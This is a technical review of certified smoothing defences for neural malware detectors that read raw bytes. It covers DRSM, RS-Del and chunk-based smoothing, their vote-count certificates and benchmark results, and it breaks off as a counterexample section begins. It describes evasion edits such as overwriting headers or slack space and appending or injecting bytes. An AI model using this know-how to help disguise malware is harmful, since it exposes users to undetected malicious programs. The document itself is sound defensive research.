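# Randomized and derandomized smoothing certificates for malware detectors that read raw bytes

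## Raw-byte malware detectors and what a certificate promises

A raw-byte malware detector is a neural network that reads a program file as a sequence of bytes and returns a probability that the program is malicious. It is a form of static analysis, which examines a file without running it. Traditional static tools match files against hand-written signatures or expert-chosen features, which people have to update as malware changes. A network that learns from the bytes themselves avoids that work, but an attacker can push the probability below the alarm threshold by adding or altering bytes that the program never uses, without changing what the program does.

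Smoothing defends against such edits by running the network on many reduced copies of the file and taking a vote, rather than running it once on the whole file. A small edit affects only some of the copies, so it may not overturn a large majority. In some cases the defender can prove that no edit of a stated size would have changed the outcome, and this proof is called a certificate. Researchers have built smoothed malware detectors in two ways, by voting over separate windows of the file and by voting over copies with bytes deleted at random.

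### The layout of a Windows executable

Windows programs use the Portable Executable (PE) format. The file opens with a 64-byte MS-DOS header. Modern Windows needs only the letters MZ at the start of this header and a four-byte pointer at the end, which gives the position of the PE header. It ignores the 58 bytes in between. The PE header describes the program. The section table follows, with an entry for each section that gives its name, its position and size in the file, and the address at which Windows should load it into memory. The sections hold the program's content, such as machine code in .text, global variables in .data, and icons and other resources in .rsrc.

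Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017) point out in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* that only the MS-DOS header of a Windows executable has a fixed position. Pointers locate everything else, so rearranging the large blocks of a program, or the functions within its code, does not change what the program does, as long as the addresses are corrected.

Attackers also favor two other regions of the file. The first is slack space, the padding that build tools add to the end of each section to bring it to a round size, commonly a multiple of 512 bytes. The program ignores these bytes. The second is the region after the last section, which lies outside every boundary in the section table. Some installers store data there, but Windows does not need it to start the program.

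### Edits that keep a program working

An attacker cannot change a program's bytes as freely as the pixels of a photograph, because neighbouring bytes depend on one another. Saha, Wang and colleagues (2023) warn in *Adversarial Robustness of Learning-based Static Malware Classifiers* that an arbitrary change can stop the malware from working or corrupt the file. Four kinds of edit avoid this.

| Edit | What the attacker does | File length | Existing bytes |
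|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting | Fills unused bytes in the DOS header or slack space, or alters header fields that do not affect execution | Unchanged | Stay in place |
| Appending | Adds bytes after the last section | Grows | Stay in place |
| Injection | Adds bytes inside the file, for instance by enlarging a header, and corrects the pointers | Grows | Later bytes shift |
| Rewriting instructions | Swaps instructions for equivalents, or moves code elsewhere and leaves a jump behind | Unchanged or grows | Change in many scattered places |

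A patch, in the strict sense, is one contiguous block of existing bytes that the attacker overwrites. In their preprint, Saha and colleagues also use the word for appended bytes.

Any of these edits can be broken down into single-byte insertions, deletions and substitutions, whatever it means for the program. The edit distance, or Levenshtein distance, between two files is the smallest number of these operations that turns one into the other. In *Certified Robustness of Learning-based Static Malware Detectors*, Huang, Bauer and colleagues (2023) measured this distance for five published attacks and found medians from 17 bytes, for an attack on the DOS header, to 2.10 MB, for one that appends whole sections of benign programs. A single certificate is unlikely to be useful across that range, which spans five orders of magnitude.

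### How MalConv scores a file

MalConv, the network that Raff and colleagues introduced, sits underneath most of the smoothed detectors. It works in five steps.

1. It brings every file to the same length. Suciu, Coull and Johns (2018), in *Exploring Adversarial Examples in Malware Detection*, describe the usual set-up: a special padding token fills up files shorter than 2 MB, and whatever lies beyond 2 MB in a longer file drops out.
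2. A lookup table, learned in training, turns each byte into a vector of eight numbers. The byte's own value would mislead the network. In machine code 0x74 means "jump if equal" and 0x75 means "jump if not equal", while in a text string they are the letters t and u. Closeness on the scale from 0 to 255 carries no meaning.
3. A set of 128 filters passes over the file in blocks of 500 bytes that do not overlap, about 4,200 blocks for a full 2 MB. Each filter computes two responses to a block and multiplies them, so that one acts as a gate on the other.
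4. For each filter, the network keeps only the largest response found anywhere in the file. This is max-pooling, and it leaves 128 numbers.
5. A final stage turns those numbers into a probability. Kolosnjaji, Demontis and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Malware Binaries*, give the customary rule: a score of 0.5 or more means malware.

Raff and colleagues chose max-pooling over averaging because many informative features occur only once in a file, and averaging over thousands of blocks would dilute them. But with max-pooling, at most 128 blocks, or 64,000 bytes, determine the classification of a two-million-byte file. An attacker can therefore replace the original values without touching the malicious code, by adding a single block that activates the right filters more strongly than anything in the original file. When Raff and colleagues traced the decisive blocks in 224 files, 58 to 61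 per cent of those blocks lay in the PE header, so it is not very surprising that edits to padding and headers can evade detection. Saha and colleagues report that the bytes Suciu and his co-authors appended let malware evade MalConv more than 70 per cent of the time.

MalConv is old by now, and it was never the only network of its kind. *Adversarial EXEmples* (Demetrio, Coull and colleagues, 2020) describes a deeper network that alternates five layers of convolution and pooling, and *Bytes to Threats* (2026) follows the field from convolutional networks to Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. The certificates don't depend on which network is used, because they are computed only from its votes.

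### Votes on reduced copies

A smoothed detector combines a base classifier, which is a network that can score an incomplete file, with a rule for producing incomplete copies of a whole file. Its decision depends on p(x), the share of all incomplete copies of file x that the base classifier calls malware. In the simplest version, the smoothed detector calls x malware if p(x) exceeds one half. Huang and colleagues allow a different cut-off, which makes one class easier to defend and the other harder.

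The protection comes from each edit affecting only a few of the copies. If the copies are windows, each byte is in exactly one of them, so overwriting that byte can change only one vote. If the copies come from random deletion at a rate of 99.5 per cent, each byte survives in only one copy out of 200 on average, and the edit leaves the other 199 unchanged. The base classifier doesn't need to be robust, because the defender can assume that every copy containing an edited byte votes the way the attacker wants, and then check whether enough votes remain.

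The approach needs a base classifier that can work from fragments. This suits static detectors, since a program with most of its bytes missing can't be run to observe its behaviour. Even for static detection, there was early evidence against it. Before settling on MalConv, Raff and colleagues trained networks on fragments of 500 to 10,000 bytes. Accuracy reached 95 per cent at best but often fell to between 65 and 80 per cent on new data. Most of any program is standard code, so a fragment labelled malicious because it came from malware usually contains nothing malicious, and the network memorises it instead of learning from it. Averaging the scores of several random fragments did not help, and Raff and colleagues concluded that a detector needs the whole file as input.

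That result matters for window voting, but Saha and colleagues use much bigger pieces. They cut MalConv's input into between 4 and 24 windows of very roughly 85 to 500 KB each, which are far more likely to contain something informative. Random deletion keeps bytes from all over the file, so no copy is limited to an uninformative region, but at high deletion rates almost no instructions survive intact. The clean accuracy of the smoothed detectors tests whether either kind of copy, windowed or randomly deleted, still holds enough to classify a file.

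### What a certificate states

Huang and colleagues define a certificate for edits counted in bytes. A certificate of radius r, for detector f at file x, is a guarantee that

f(x′) = f(x) for every file x′ within edit distance r of x.

The file's certified radius is the largest r for which the method can give this guarantee. Other certificates give the same kind of guarantee for a different set of edits, such as all possible ways to overwrite one contiguous block up to a given length.

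Testing attacks can't establish what a certificate does, because there are too many files to try. Huang and colleagues count more than 10^606 different files within 128 bytes of a 10 KB file. Most of them would not run, and some would no longer be malicious. Including them leaves the guarantee valid but stronger than necessary. Excluding them would require specifying which edited files still work as the original did, and that set is hard even to describe. Including them may well make the certified radius smaller than it could be, though, because the proof has to hold against edits that no attacker would make.

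A certificate concerns only the stability of a detector's verdict, so a wrong verdict can also be certified. If the method fails to certify a file at some radius, that doesn't show whether an attack exists, because the methods are conservative and the verdict may be much more stable than they can prove.

The defender never sees the original malware, so the certificate has to be computed for the file the attacker has edited. If the attacker made at most c edits and the detector certifies the edited file at a radius of c or more, the original lies inside the certified set and gets the same verdict. This argument requires a distance that is the same in both directions, as Levenshtein distance is. If the attacker can only append bytes, recovering the original means deleting them, so the certificate must cover deletions. A "benign" verdict certified at a radius of 50 bytes therefore rules out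 that the file was made with 50 or fewer edits from one the detector would have flagged, but it doesn't rule out 51 edits.

### Counting the copies or sampling them

When a file yields only a few windows, the defender can run the base classifier on every one and count the votes. The certificate is then deterministic because it follows from the vote counts by arithmetic, with no chance of error.

With random deletion, the defender can't feasibly compute p(x) exactly, because a file of n bytes has 2^n possible sets of surviving bytes and n is often in the millions. The defender has to estimate p(x) from a sample instead. Huang and colleagues draw 1,000 copies to decide the verdict and 4,000 to certify it. From the 4,000 votes they compute a lower confidence bound, a value that the true share exceeds with probability at least 1 − α, with α set to 0.05. They derive the radius from that bound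 instead of the raw count. If all 4,000 votes are for malware, the exact binomial lower bound on the true share is about 99.92 per cent, so the proof still has to allow for about 0.08 per cent of copies being classified differently.

The resulting certificate is probabilistic. Its 95 per cent confidence refers to the random draw of copies, not to the share of attacks that fail. If the sample is representative, the guarantee covers every edit in the set, but if the sample happens to overstate the winning class's share of the vote, the stated radius may be too large. Over a large test set, up to one certificate in twenty could be unsound on average. A defender who wants a lower error rate can reduce α, which requires more samples or a slightly smaller radius.

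### Clean and certified accuracy on ten files

Take a test set of five malicious and five benign files, with the verdict of a smoothed detector and the certified radius for each.

| File | Truth | Verdict | Certified radius (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Malware | Malware | 200 |
| 2 | Malware | Malware | 150 |
| 3 | Malware | Malware | 150 |
| 4 | Malware | Malware | 40 |
| 5 | Malware | Benign | 90 |
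| 6 | Benign | Benign | 200 |
| 7 | Benign | Benign | 150 |
| 8 | Benign | Benign | 40 |
| 9 | Benign | Benign | 40 |
| 10 | Benign | Benign | 0 |

The detector classifies nine of the ten files correctly, so its clean accuracy is 90 per cent. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of files that it classifies correctly and certifies at r or more. This is 80 per cent at 40 bytes (eight files), 50 per cent at 128 bytes (files 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7) and 20 per cent at 200 bytes (two files). File 5 has a fairly large radius but doesn't count towards certified accuracy because the detector misclassifies it.

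Certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under attack. Against an attacker limited to 128 edits per file, this detector will classify at least five of the ten files correctly, and possibly as many as nine.

Certified accuracy can mislead when the test set mixes both classes. A detector that called every file malware would be right about half of a balanced set, and no edit could change its output, so it would score 50 per cent certified accuracy at every radius while being useless. A certified accuracy near 50 per cent is therefore hard to interpret without separate figures for malware and benign files. In the toy set, three of the five malware files and two of the five benign files count towards it.

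### The datasets

Experiments on raw bytes need raw files, and benign files are harder to obtain than malware. Researchers share collections of malware, but many holders of benign programs do not release them. Files from a fresh Windows installation are not an adequate substitute, because Raff and colleagues report that networks trained on such data learned to recognise files "from Microsoft" rather than benign files in general, and did badly on files from elsewhere.

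EMBER, which Anderson and Roth published in 2018, is the best-known collection. It lists features for 1.1 million Windows files but doesn't contain the files themselves. The version that Demetrio and colleagues describe has 2,381 features per file, including imports, header properties and byte statistics. Researchers can use hashes to find the malicious files elsewhere, but the benign ones are available only as feature vectors, from which the programs cannot be rebuilt. EMBER2024, which Joyce and colleagues released in 2025, covers more than 3.2 million files in six formats and again supplies hashes, metadata, feature vectors and labels. BODMAS, which Yang and colleagues published in 2021, lets researchers obtain its 57,293 malicious programs as files, but its 77,142 benign ones only as feature vectors.

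Most of the smoothing results use three other datasets, including VTFeed and Sleipnir2. Lucas and colleagues assembled VTFeed from VirusTotal, a service that runs submitted files through many antivirus products. The terms of use are strict, so Huang and colleagues kept their VTFeed experiments on a local server, and Keane Lucas trained models on VTFeed for Saha and colleagues. Huang and colleagues compiled Sleipnir2 from public sources, following an earlier method by Al-Dujaili and colleagues.

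Saha and colleagues built PACE to address the shortage of benign files. They gathered 15,568 benign programs, about half of them from the software site SourceForge and only 89 from Windows itself, and made the collection public. The online repository VirusShare supplied 524,296 of their 535,137 malicious files.

### From images to executables

Certified smoothing began with image classifiers. In 2019 Lecuyer and colleagues, and then Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, proved guarantees for classifiers that vote over copies of an image with random noise added. Adding noise makes no sense for bytes, whose values are labels, but two papers that Levine and Feizi published in 2020 hide parts of the image instead, an approach that could also work for bytes. In one, each copy hides a random selection of pixels, which gives a guarantee against a limited number of altered pixels anywhere in the image. In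 the other, each copy keeps a single band of the image and hides the rest, which gives a guarantee against changes confined to a patch. This method is called derandomized smoothing because there are few enough bands to use them all instead of sampling at random.

Smoothing methods for executables appeared in early 2023. Huang and colleagues posted the first preprint on RS-Del (randomized deletion smoothing) on 31 January. Saha and colleagues followed on 20 March with smoothed-MalConv, a detector they later renamed DRSM, which uses windows of bytes in place of Levine and Feizi's bands. Later that year, Gibert and colleagues derived certificates against patches and appended bytes for chunk-based smoothing, a closely related scheme.

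Both early groups claim to have been first. Huang and colleagues limit their claim to certified defences for sequence classifiers under edit distance, and they treat DRSM as concurrent work. In their preprint, Saha and colleagues claim the first adaptation of derandomized smoothing to malware detection, which the dates support. In the final version, they claim the first certified robustness for static detection of malicious executables. This is hard to defend as worded, because the RS-Del preprint appeared seven weeks before theirs and certified the same kind of detector. Broader claims must also account for the malware classifier that Íncer Romeo and colleagues built in 2018. It used hand-crafted features and was provably robust because an increase in certain features could never lower the malware score. Among detectors that read raw bytes, RS-Del appears to have been first with a certificate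 for edit distance, and DRSM first with one for a contiguous block.

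## Certifying against an overwritten block by voting over windows

When a detector votes over windows, an overwritten block can change only the votes of the windows it overlaps. The certificate therefore depends on how many windows a block of a given length can overlap, and on whether the vote margin is large enough that changing that many votes would not change the detector's decision.

### Training and voting

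Two groups have built detectors on this principle. *DRSM* (Saha, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents the final form of one group's detector, which uses MalConv as its base classifier. The other group introduced chunk-based smoothing in *Certified robustness of static deep learning-based malware detectors* (Gibert, Zizzo and Le, 2023), then extended it and tested it with three networks in *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-Based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (Gibert, Le and colleagues, 2024).

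Both groups train the base classifier on single windows. Each window carries the label of the file it came from, so many labels are misleading, as they were for the fragments that Raff and colleagues tried. With voting, though, the base classifier only has to be right about more than half of the windows in a file, and it doesn't matter which ones.

DRSM uses a separate network for each window position. In the first version of the detector, Saha and colleagues cut a 250 KB input into five windows of 50 KB and trained five copies of MalConv, one per position. The code that Saha, Wang and colleagues published as *DRSM* keeps this arrangement and has a training option for choosing the position. Gibert and colleagues train a single network for all positions. On each pass through the training files, they pick a random starting point in every file and give the network only the next w bytes, the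 length of one window. Training takes little compute because the input is so short. Either arrangement works for the certificate, as long as each vote depends only on the bytes in one window.

DRSM first pads or truncates each file to 2 MB, so every file yields the same number of windows. The model's name includes this number, so DRSM-24 has 24 windows of about 85 KB each. Gibert and colleagues divide each file at its original length and pad only the last window, so longer files have more votes. With their smallest windows (512 bytes), a 100 KB file has about 200 votes and a 1 MB file about 2,000.

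Each window then gets one vote, malware or benign, regardless of the network's confidence, so a score of 0.51 counts as much as 0.99. The class with more votes wins, and both groups break ties towards malware. Saha and colleagues consider the equal weights a limitation, because the header is usually more informative than the data section.

### From vote counts to a certificate

Let n_m be the number of windows that vote malware and n_b the number that vote benign. Suppose the attacker overwrites p consecutive bytes of a file whose windows are w bytes long. Even a block shorter than a window can straddle a boundary and touch two windows. For the general case, both groups use

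Δ = ⌈p/w⌉ + 1

as the largest number of windows that the block can touch, where the brackets mean rounding up.

The defender assumes the worst, which is that all Δ windows used to vote malware and now vote benign. Each flip takes a vote from one side and gives it to the other, so the vote margin shrinks by two. After the attack the margin is at least n_m − n_b − 2Δ. A tie still means malware, so the malware verdict holds if

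n_m ≥ n_b + 2Δ.

A benign verdict doesn't survive a tie, so it needs n_b > n_m + 2Δ.

Suppose DRSM-24 counts 17 votes for malware and 7 for benign on a file. The margin is 10, so flipping five windows would leave a tie at 12 each, and the verdict would still be malware because ties count as malware. By the formula, the certificate therefore covers an overwritten block of up to four window lengths, or about 340 KB, at any position and with any contents. If the 17 votes had been for benign instead, five flips would have changed the verdict to malware, so the certificate would cover only up to three window lengths.

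The formula for Δ is safe, and it gives the exact maximum number of windows a block can touch unless p is one more than a multiple of w, in which case it gives one too many. A block touches the most windows when its first byte is the last byte of a window. The other p − 1 bytes then spread over ⌈(p − 1)/w⌉ further windows, so the exact maximum is ⌈(p − 1)/w⌉ + 1. For example, a block of w + 1 bytes touches at most two windows, but the formula gives three. A single overwritten byte touches one window and the formula gives two, but Gibert and colleagues exclude this case by stating their theorem for p > 1.

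Both groups compute the certificate from the vote totals alone, although the positions of the votes matter too. Suppose that 14 of 24 windows vote malware and the block can touch three neighbouring windows (Δ = 3). The rule requires 15 malware votes, so the file gets no certificate. But if no three neighbouring windows all vote malware, the attacker can flip at most two malware votes, and the resulting tie still counts as malware. A defender who already has the votes could check every run of Δ neighbouring windows with very little extra computation, and would certify some additional files. The check certifies no additional files at Δ = 2, because any majority of the windows includes two neighbours.

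To deal with added bytes, the chunk-based scheme of Gibert and colleagues also includes a preprocessing step that pads each section of the program to a whole number of windows. If the detector applies this step before it cuts the file, a block that runs from one section into the next can touch one more window than the formula allows. The patch theorem must then either allow an extra window for each section boundary the block crosses or require that the block stay within one section. The proof for patches treats the file as a plain sequence of windows and doesn't cover this case.

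A defender who receives an edited file can certify that file instead of the original, because overwriting the same block with its original bytes would restore the original file. To rule out disguised malware, the defender has to certify a benign verdict, which must meet the stricter condition.

### Several blocks

Gibert and colleagues extend the certificate to an attacker who overwrites K separate blocks of lengths p₁ to p_K. They add up the windows that each block could touch:

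Δ = (⌈p₁/w⌉ + 1) + … + (⌈p_K/w⌉ + 1).

The condition on the votes stays the same. Scattering the edits increases the margin the file needs, because each block may straddle a window boundary. With 512-byte windows, one block of 500 bytes touches at most two windows. Ten blocks of 50 bytes alter the same number of bytes but can touch 20 windows, so the file needs a margin of 40 votes instead of four.

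With only a few windows, the extension can handle only a few blocks. DRSM-24 can tolerate at most 12 flipped windows, a limit that six small blocks can reach. DRSM-8 can tolerate at most four, which two small blocks can reach. Saha and colleagues restrict their certificate to a single block.

### The majority a file needs

If n windows vote and together cover L bytes, the condition for a malware verdict becomes

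n_m/n ≥ 1/2 + Δ/n,

and Δ/n lies between p/L + 1/n and p/L + 2/n. The required majority is therefore half of the votes, plus the fraction of the input that the attacker overwrites, plus a surcharge worth one or two windows. Against a block that covers 10 per cent of the input, the detector needs a little more than 60 per cent of the votes.

Smaller windows reduce the share of votes that a block can change, but never below p/L, so no window size can certify a verdict against a block that covers half of the input. Smaller windows also give the base classifier less to work with, so the votes may become less unanimous. Whether a smaller window certifies more files depends on which effect is larger.

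### DRSM's certified accuracy

Saha and colleagues took a MalConv model that others had trained on EMBER, retrained it on VTFeed and PACE, and tested it only on files from PACE. Their main results assume Δ = 2, which covers any block up to the length of one window. The table gives the number of votes needed by a file that fills the 2 MB input, and the certified accuracy on the test set.

| Model | Window (approx.) | Votes needed for malware | Votes needed for benign | Certified accuracy, Δ = 2 |
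|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRSM-4 | 500 KB | 4 of 4 | Impossible | 12.20% |
| DRSM-8 | 250 KB | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 40.85% |
| DRSM-12 | 170 KB | 8 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 46.21% |
| DRSM-16 | 125 KB | 10 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 49.17% |
| DRSM-20 | 100 KB | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 52.68% |
| DRSM-24 | 85 KB | 14 of 24 | 15 of 24 | 53.97% |

DRSM-4 needs a vote of 4 to 0, DRSM-8 needs 6 to 2, and DRSM-24 needs 14 to 10. As expected, certified accuracy rises as the required share of malware votes falls from 100 to 58 per cent.

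DRSM-4's certified accuracy of 12.2 per cent comes entirely from the tie rule. In the first version of the detector, both classes needed a strict majority after the attack, and the model with four windows had a certified accuracy of zero. Saha and colleagues later let a malware verdict stand in a tie, so a 4 to 0 vote for malware is enough to certify it. A benign verdict would still need a fifth vote, which four windows cannot supply. All the files that DRSM-4 certifies are therefore malware, and a defender can never use its certificates to rule out that a file with a benign verdict is disguised malware.

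DRSM-24 classifies 90.24 per cent of the test files correctly, but about 36 per cent of all test files have a correct verdict and no certificate. The winning margin for each of these files is four votes or fewer, so the method can't rule out that overwriting two bytes, one on each side of a window boundary, would change the verdict.

On new files, vote margins also decline more than the accuracy of the verdicts. DRSM-8 certifies 52.74 per cent of its training files but only 40.85 per cent of its test files, while its clean accuracy falls by less than two points.

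### Comparing models at the same number of bytes

The results at Δ = 2 are directly comparable across models for blocks of up to about 80 KB, which touch at most two windows in every model. They aren't comparable for longer blocks, because Δ = 2 covers any block of up to 500 KB in DRSM-4 but only up to about 85 KB in DRSM-24. In an appendix, Saha and colleagues also list certified accuracy by number of overwritten bytes. Each certificate holds up to a whole number of windows, so the next table uses the smallest listed budget that covers the block. DRSM-4 has only one entry, which by the formula applies to every block up to one window long.

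| Model | 240 KB block | 480 KB block | 700 KB block |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRSM-4 | 12.20% | 12.20% | 0% |
| DRSM-8 | 40.85% | 18.85% | 3.70% |
| DRSM-12 | 32.90% | 24.21% | 4.25% |
| DRSM-16 | 31.79% | 17.01% | 8.32% |
| DRSM-20 | 38.82% | 21.81% | 13.12% |
| DRSM-24 | 45.10% | 21.26% | 8.50% |

The steady improvement with more windows has gone. DRSM-24 is best at 240 KB, DRSM-12 at 480 KB and DRSM-20 at 700 KB.

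Rounding explains some of this. A 240 KB block is just within the length of one DRSM-8 window, so the certificate counts two windows as affected, which is the minimum. The block is longer than one DRSM-12 window, so there the certificate counts three. Both models then need 75 per cent of the votes, and the larger windows of DRSM-8 seem to produce more agreement.

To certify a file against a 480 KB overwritten block, DRSM-12 needs 10 of 12 votes (83 per cent) and DRSM-24 needs 19 of 24 (79 per cent). DRSM-12 still certifies more files, presumably because a 170 KB window is easier to classify than an 85 KB one. But neighbouring models differ so little that another training run might change their order.

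The appendix also contradicts the main text, where Saha and colleagues write that their models reach 37 to 64 per cent certified accuracy against a 200 KB perturbation. The appendix's test-set figures for a block of that length range from 12.2 to 47.13 per cent.

The first version of the detector shows the effect of window size more clearly, because Saha and colleagues held the block at 20 KB and the input at 250 KB. Certified accuracy rose from 36.04 per cent with 50 KB windows to 49.03 per cent with 25 KB windows and 62.32 per cent with 10 KB windows. They measured this on the training files, so certified accuracy would probably be lower on new files, but the arithmetic also favours smaller windows. Certifying a file against a 20 KB block requires all five votes with 50 KB windows, but only 16 of 25 with 10 KB windows.

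This version also has separate figures for malware, which the final paper lacks. With 10 KB windows, the detector certified 76.44 per cent of the malicious files. The set was balanced, which implies about 48 per cent for the benign files. The tie rule can't explain the gap, since both classes needed a strict majority in this version. The base classifiers apparently agreed more about malware than about benign programs, but a defender checking whether a received file is disguised malware needs to certify benign verdicts.

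### Many small windows on BODMAS

Gibert and colleagues used only the BODMAS files of up to 1 MB, which left 39,360 benign and 37,742 malicious programs. They trained on the older files and tested on the most recent ones. The public release of BODMAS lacks the benign files, so another group would need its own source of benign programs to repeat the experiment.

Block size is measured as a percentage of each file. The results below are for MalConv with the smallest and largest windows tested. The second column gives the approximate majority that a file with many windows needs.

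| Block, share of file | Majority needed | Certified accuracy, w = 512 | Certified accuracy, w = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 51% | 95.36% | 91.96% |
| 10% | 60% | 93.49% | 89.77% |
| 20% | 70% | 88.21% | 83.52% |
| 30% | 80% | 80.46% | 71.59% |
| 40% | 90% | 62.49% | 49.06% |
| 45% | 95% | 40.26% | 25.34% |
| 50% | Impossible | 0% | 0% |

A file can be certified against a block of 40 per cent only if at least 90 per cent of its windows vote for the correct class, and 62.49 per cent of the test files met that condition. Applying the same reasoning to the rest of the column and adding up the results shows that the base classifier was right about at least 82 per cent of the 512-byte windows in an average test file. That is better than the 65 to 80 per cent that Raff and colleagues often saw when they tried fragments on new data, although the two experiments used different networks and files.

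Larger windows certify less mainly because of short files. Gibert and colleagues give the example of a 10,000-byte program, which yields only three windows of 4,096 bytes. Even if all three vote malware, a block that crosses one boundary can flip two of them and change the verdict. The same program yields 20 windows of 512 bytes, and if all 20 vote malware, the verdict stays the same even after ten votes flip.

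The trend has exceptions. MalConv with 1,024-byte windows certified 89.64 per cent of files against a block of 10 per cent, less than the 91.63 per cent it certified with 2,048-byte windows. This model was also the weakest of the four MalConv models on unmodified files, so the training run may be the cause. MalConvGCT, a variant of MalConv with a second sub-network that supplies context, certified 93.78 per cent with 1,024-byte windows, its best result among the four sizes.

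The choice of network made little difference at 512 bytes. AvastConv, which stacks four convolutional layers and averages their output instead of taking the maximum, reached 94.06 per cent against a block of 10 per cent and 61.55 per cent against one of 40 per cent. Both figures are within about one point of MalConv's.

### Why the chunk-based figures are so much higher

The best DRSM model certifies 47.13 per cent of its test files against a 200 KB block, which is 10 per cent of the model's 2 MB input. Chunk-based smoothing certifies 93.49 per cent against a block of 10 per cent.

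Large windows raise the share of votes needed, but by too little to account for this. DRSM-20 needs 13 of 20 votes, or 65 per cent, against the 200 KB block, while a 100 KB file with 512-byte windows needs about 61 per cent against a block covering 10 per cent of the file. Yet on BODMAS, more than 80 per cent of the files would have passed even if the detector had required 80 per cent of the votes.

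File length probably matters more. Gibert and colleagues scale the attack to the file, so the block in a 100 KB program is 10 KB long. Saha and colleagues use a block of fixed size, and a 200 KB block is twice as long as that whole program. Chunk-based smoothing couldn't certify any file under 400 KB against a 200 KB block, even if every window voted correctly. Short files are also common, since 57 per cent of the programs in BODMAS are no longer than 1 MB, based on counts from Gibert and colleagues.

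For such programs, at least half of DRSM's windows contain only padding, so it matters a lot how those windows vote. Saha and colleagues write only that the model mostly classifies padding at random and that DRSM "does not take them into consideration". This most naturally means that padding windows have no vote. Their code's README describes separate scripts for training and for certified accuracy, but gives no rule for padding.

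If padding windows don't vote, many short files can't reach a margin of four. DRSM-4 could then certify only malware longer than about 1.5 MB. The limit would be about 750 KB for DRSM-8 and 250 KB for DRSM-24. Part of the rise from 12.2 to 53.97 per cent would reflect how many test files are long enough to have content in four windows.

DRSM-8 seems more likely to ignore padding windows than to count their votes. If it did count them, the votes couldn't vary randomly between files, because each position has its own network, which would always give the same vote for a window of pure padding. A program that fits into the first window would then have one informed vote and seven fixed ones. The informed vote would decide the verdict only if the fixed votes were three for malware and four for benign. With any other split, DRSM-8 would give all such programs the same verdict, which is hard to reconcile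 with its clean accuracy of 97.79 per cent unless very few test files are that short.

Padding may also weaken the training of DRSM's later networks. In DRSM-24, the network for the last window receives real content only from files longer than about 1.9 MB, whereas Gibert and colleagues train their single network on windows from every part of every file.

The two groups also used different data, and neither tested its detector on the other's files. Gibert and colleagues don't include DRSM among the defences they compare. Measuring how much the 512-byte windows contribute would require running both detectors on the same programs, with the same block lengths in bytes.

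## Certifying against appended and injected bytes

The certificate for an overwritten block relies on every byte outside the block staying where it was. Appending satisfies this condition because the new bytes come after all the others, but injection violates it by moving everything after the insertion point.

### How one byte can change every window

A detector with 512-byte windows splits a 5,120-byte file into ten windows. If an attacker inserts one byte near the start, the last byte of each window moves into the next, and the file's final byte lands in an eleventh window. All ten original windows can now hold different bytes, so all ten votes can change. The patch certificate doesn't apply because it allows for only two changed votes after a one-byte edit.

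In practice, most of the shifted windows might well keep their votes, because the base classifier in chunk-based smoothing has seen code at many different offsets during training. But a defender can only prove that a window's vote stays the same if its bytes stay the same. MalConv, for example, reads its input in blocks of 500 bytes, so moving the content by one byte changes which bytes each filter sees together.

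### Appending to DRSM's fixed input

DRSM's input is always 2 MB long, so bytes appended to a shorter file replace padding without shifting the original bytes, and the patch certificate covers them. In DRSM-8, whose windows hold about 250 KB, a 300 KB program fills the first window and 50 KB of the second. If an attacker appends 100 KB, only the second window changes. Appending to a program longer than 2 MB has no effect, because DRSM never reads the new bytes.

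The certificate still holds if windows containing only padding do not vote. When appended bytes reach such a window, they add a vote, which changes the vote margin by one. The certificate already allows for a change of two, the effect of flipping a vote.

For programs of at least about 1 MB, the fixed input also gives a stronger guarantee that Saha and colleagues don't mention. In DRSM-24, 12 malware votes are enough for a malware verdict, so if 12 windows that the program fills completely vote malware, an attacker can't change the verdict by appending bytes, however many.

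DRSM has no comparable protection against injection. Saha and colleagues define their attacker as someone who can modify or add bytes in one contiguous portion of the file, so they treat an attack that enlarges the DOS header as fully within their threat model. But the added bytes shift everything after them, so the attack can change far more windows than the formula allows. Inserting a whole number of windows would cause the same problem, because each shifted window would be scored by a different network than before. If DRSM resists this attack in tests, that is an empirical result that the certificate doesn't guarantee.

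An injection near the end of a file is easier to handle because the defender can treat everything from the insertion point onwards as overwritten. If the attacker injects 10 KB at a point 50 KB before the end, the patch certificate has to cover a 60 KB block.

### Padding each section to whole windows

Chunk-based smoothing has no fixed input length, so added bytes can create new windows that also vote. In their 2023 workshop paper, Gibert and colleagues derived certificates for overwritten and appended bytes. Their 2024 paper extends the guarantee to injected bytes by adding a preprocessing step. It also compares the detector with others that randomly delete or mask bytes, and shows how to plot each window's score along a file.

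The preprocessing step adds zeros to the end of the headers and of every section until each one fills a whole number of windows. The detector does this to its own copy of the file, which never has to run. Here is a small program with 4,096-byte windows:

| Part of the file | Original length (bytes) | Padded length (bytes) | Windows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headers | 1,024 | 4,096 | 1 |
| Code (.text) | 10,240 | 12,288 | 3 |
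| Data (.data) | 1,536 | 4,096 | 1 |

Suppose an attacker inserts a new 2,048-byte section between the code and the data. After padding, the new section fills one window. The data section moves one window later, but its content is unchanged, so its vote is too. Without the padding, the code and data would have shared a window, and the new section would have changed the bytes in that window and the next.

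With 512-byte windows, the step changes little in most programs, because their sections are usually already a multiple of 512 bytes long. With 4,096-byte windows, it can add 3,584 zeros to a section, and the resulting window's vote counts as much as that of a window full of code. Gibert and colleagues also apply the step in training, so the base classifier learns from such windows too.

Alignment keeps inserted bytes from shifting other sections, but bytes inserted in the middle of a section still shift the rest of that section. Gibert and colleagues therefore limit their proof to content added at the end of a section, between sections, in a new section or at the end of the file.

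### The theorem for added content

Suppose the attacker adds a payload of p bytes in one of these places. As for patches, the theorem uses

Δ = ⌈p/w⌉ + 1,

but it requires only half the vote margin. A malware verdict is certified if

n_m ≥ n_b + Δ,

and a benign verdict needs n_b > n_m + Δ.

The margin can be smaller than for overwritten bytes because a new window adds a vote to one side without taking one from the other. If 10 new windows all vote benign, a malware majority shrinks by 10, whereas overwriting 10 existing windows could shrink it by 20. For several payloads, Gibert and colleagues add up the values of Δ, as they do for several patches.

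### A file on which the theorem fails

The theorem's margin is one vote too small for some files. Gibert and colleagues recognise that a payload can alter one existing window if the original content doesn't fill it. They count this window once in Δ, but flipping its vote changes the vote difference by two. The counterexample and corrected margin below are not from their paper.

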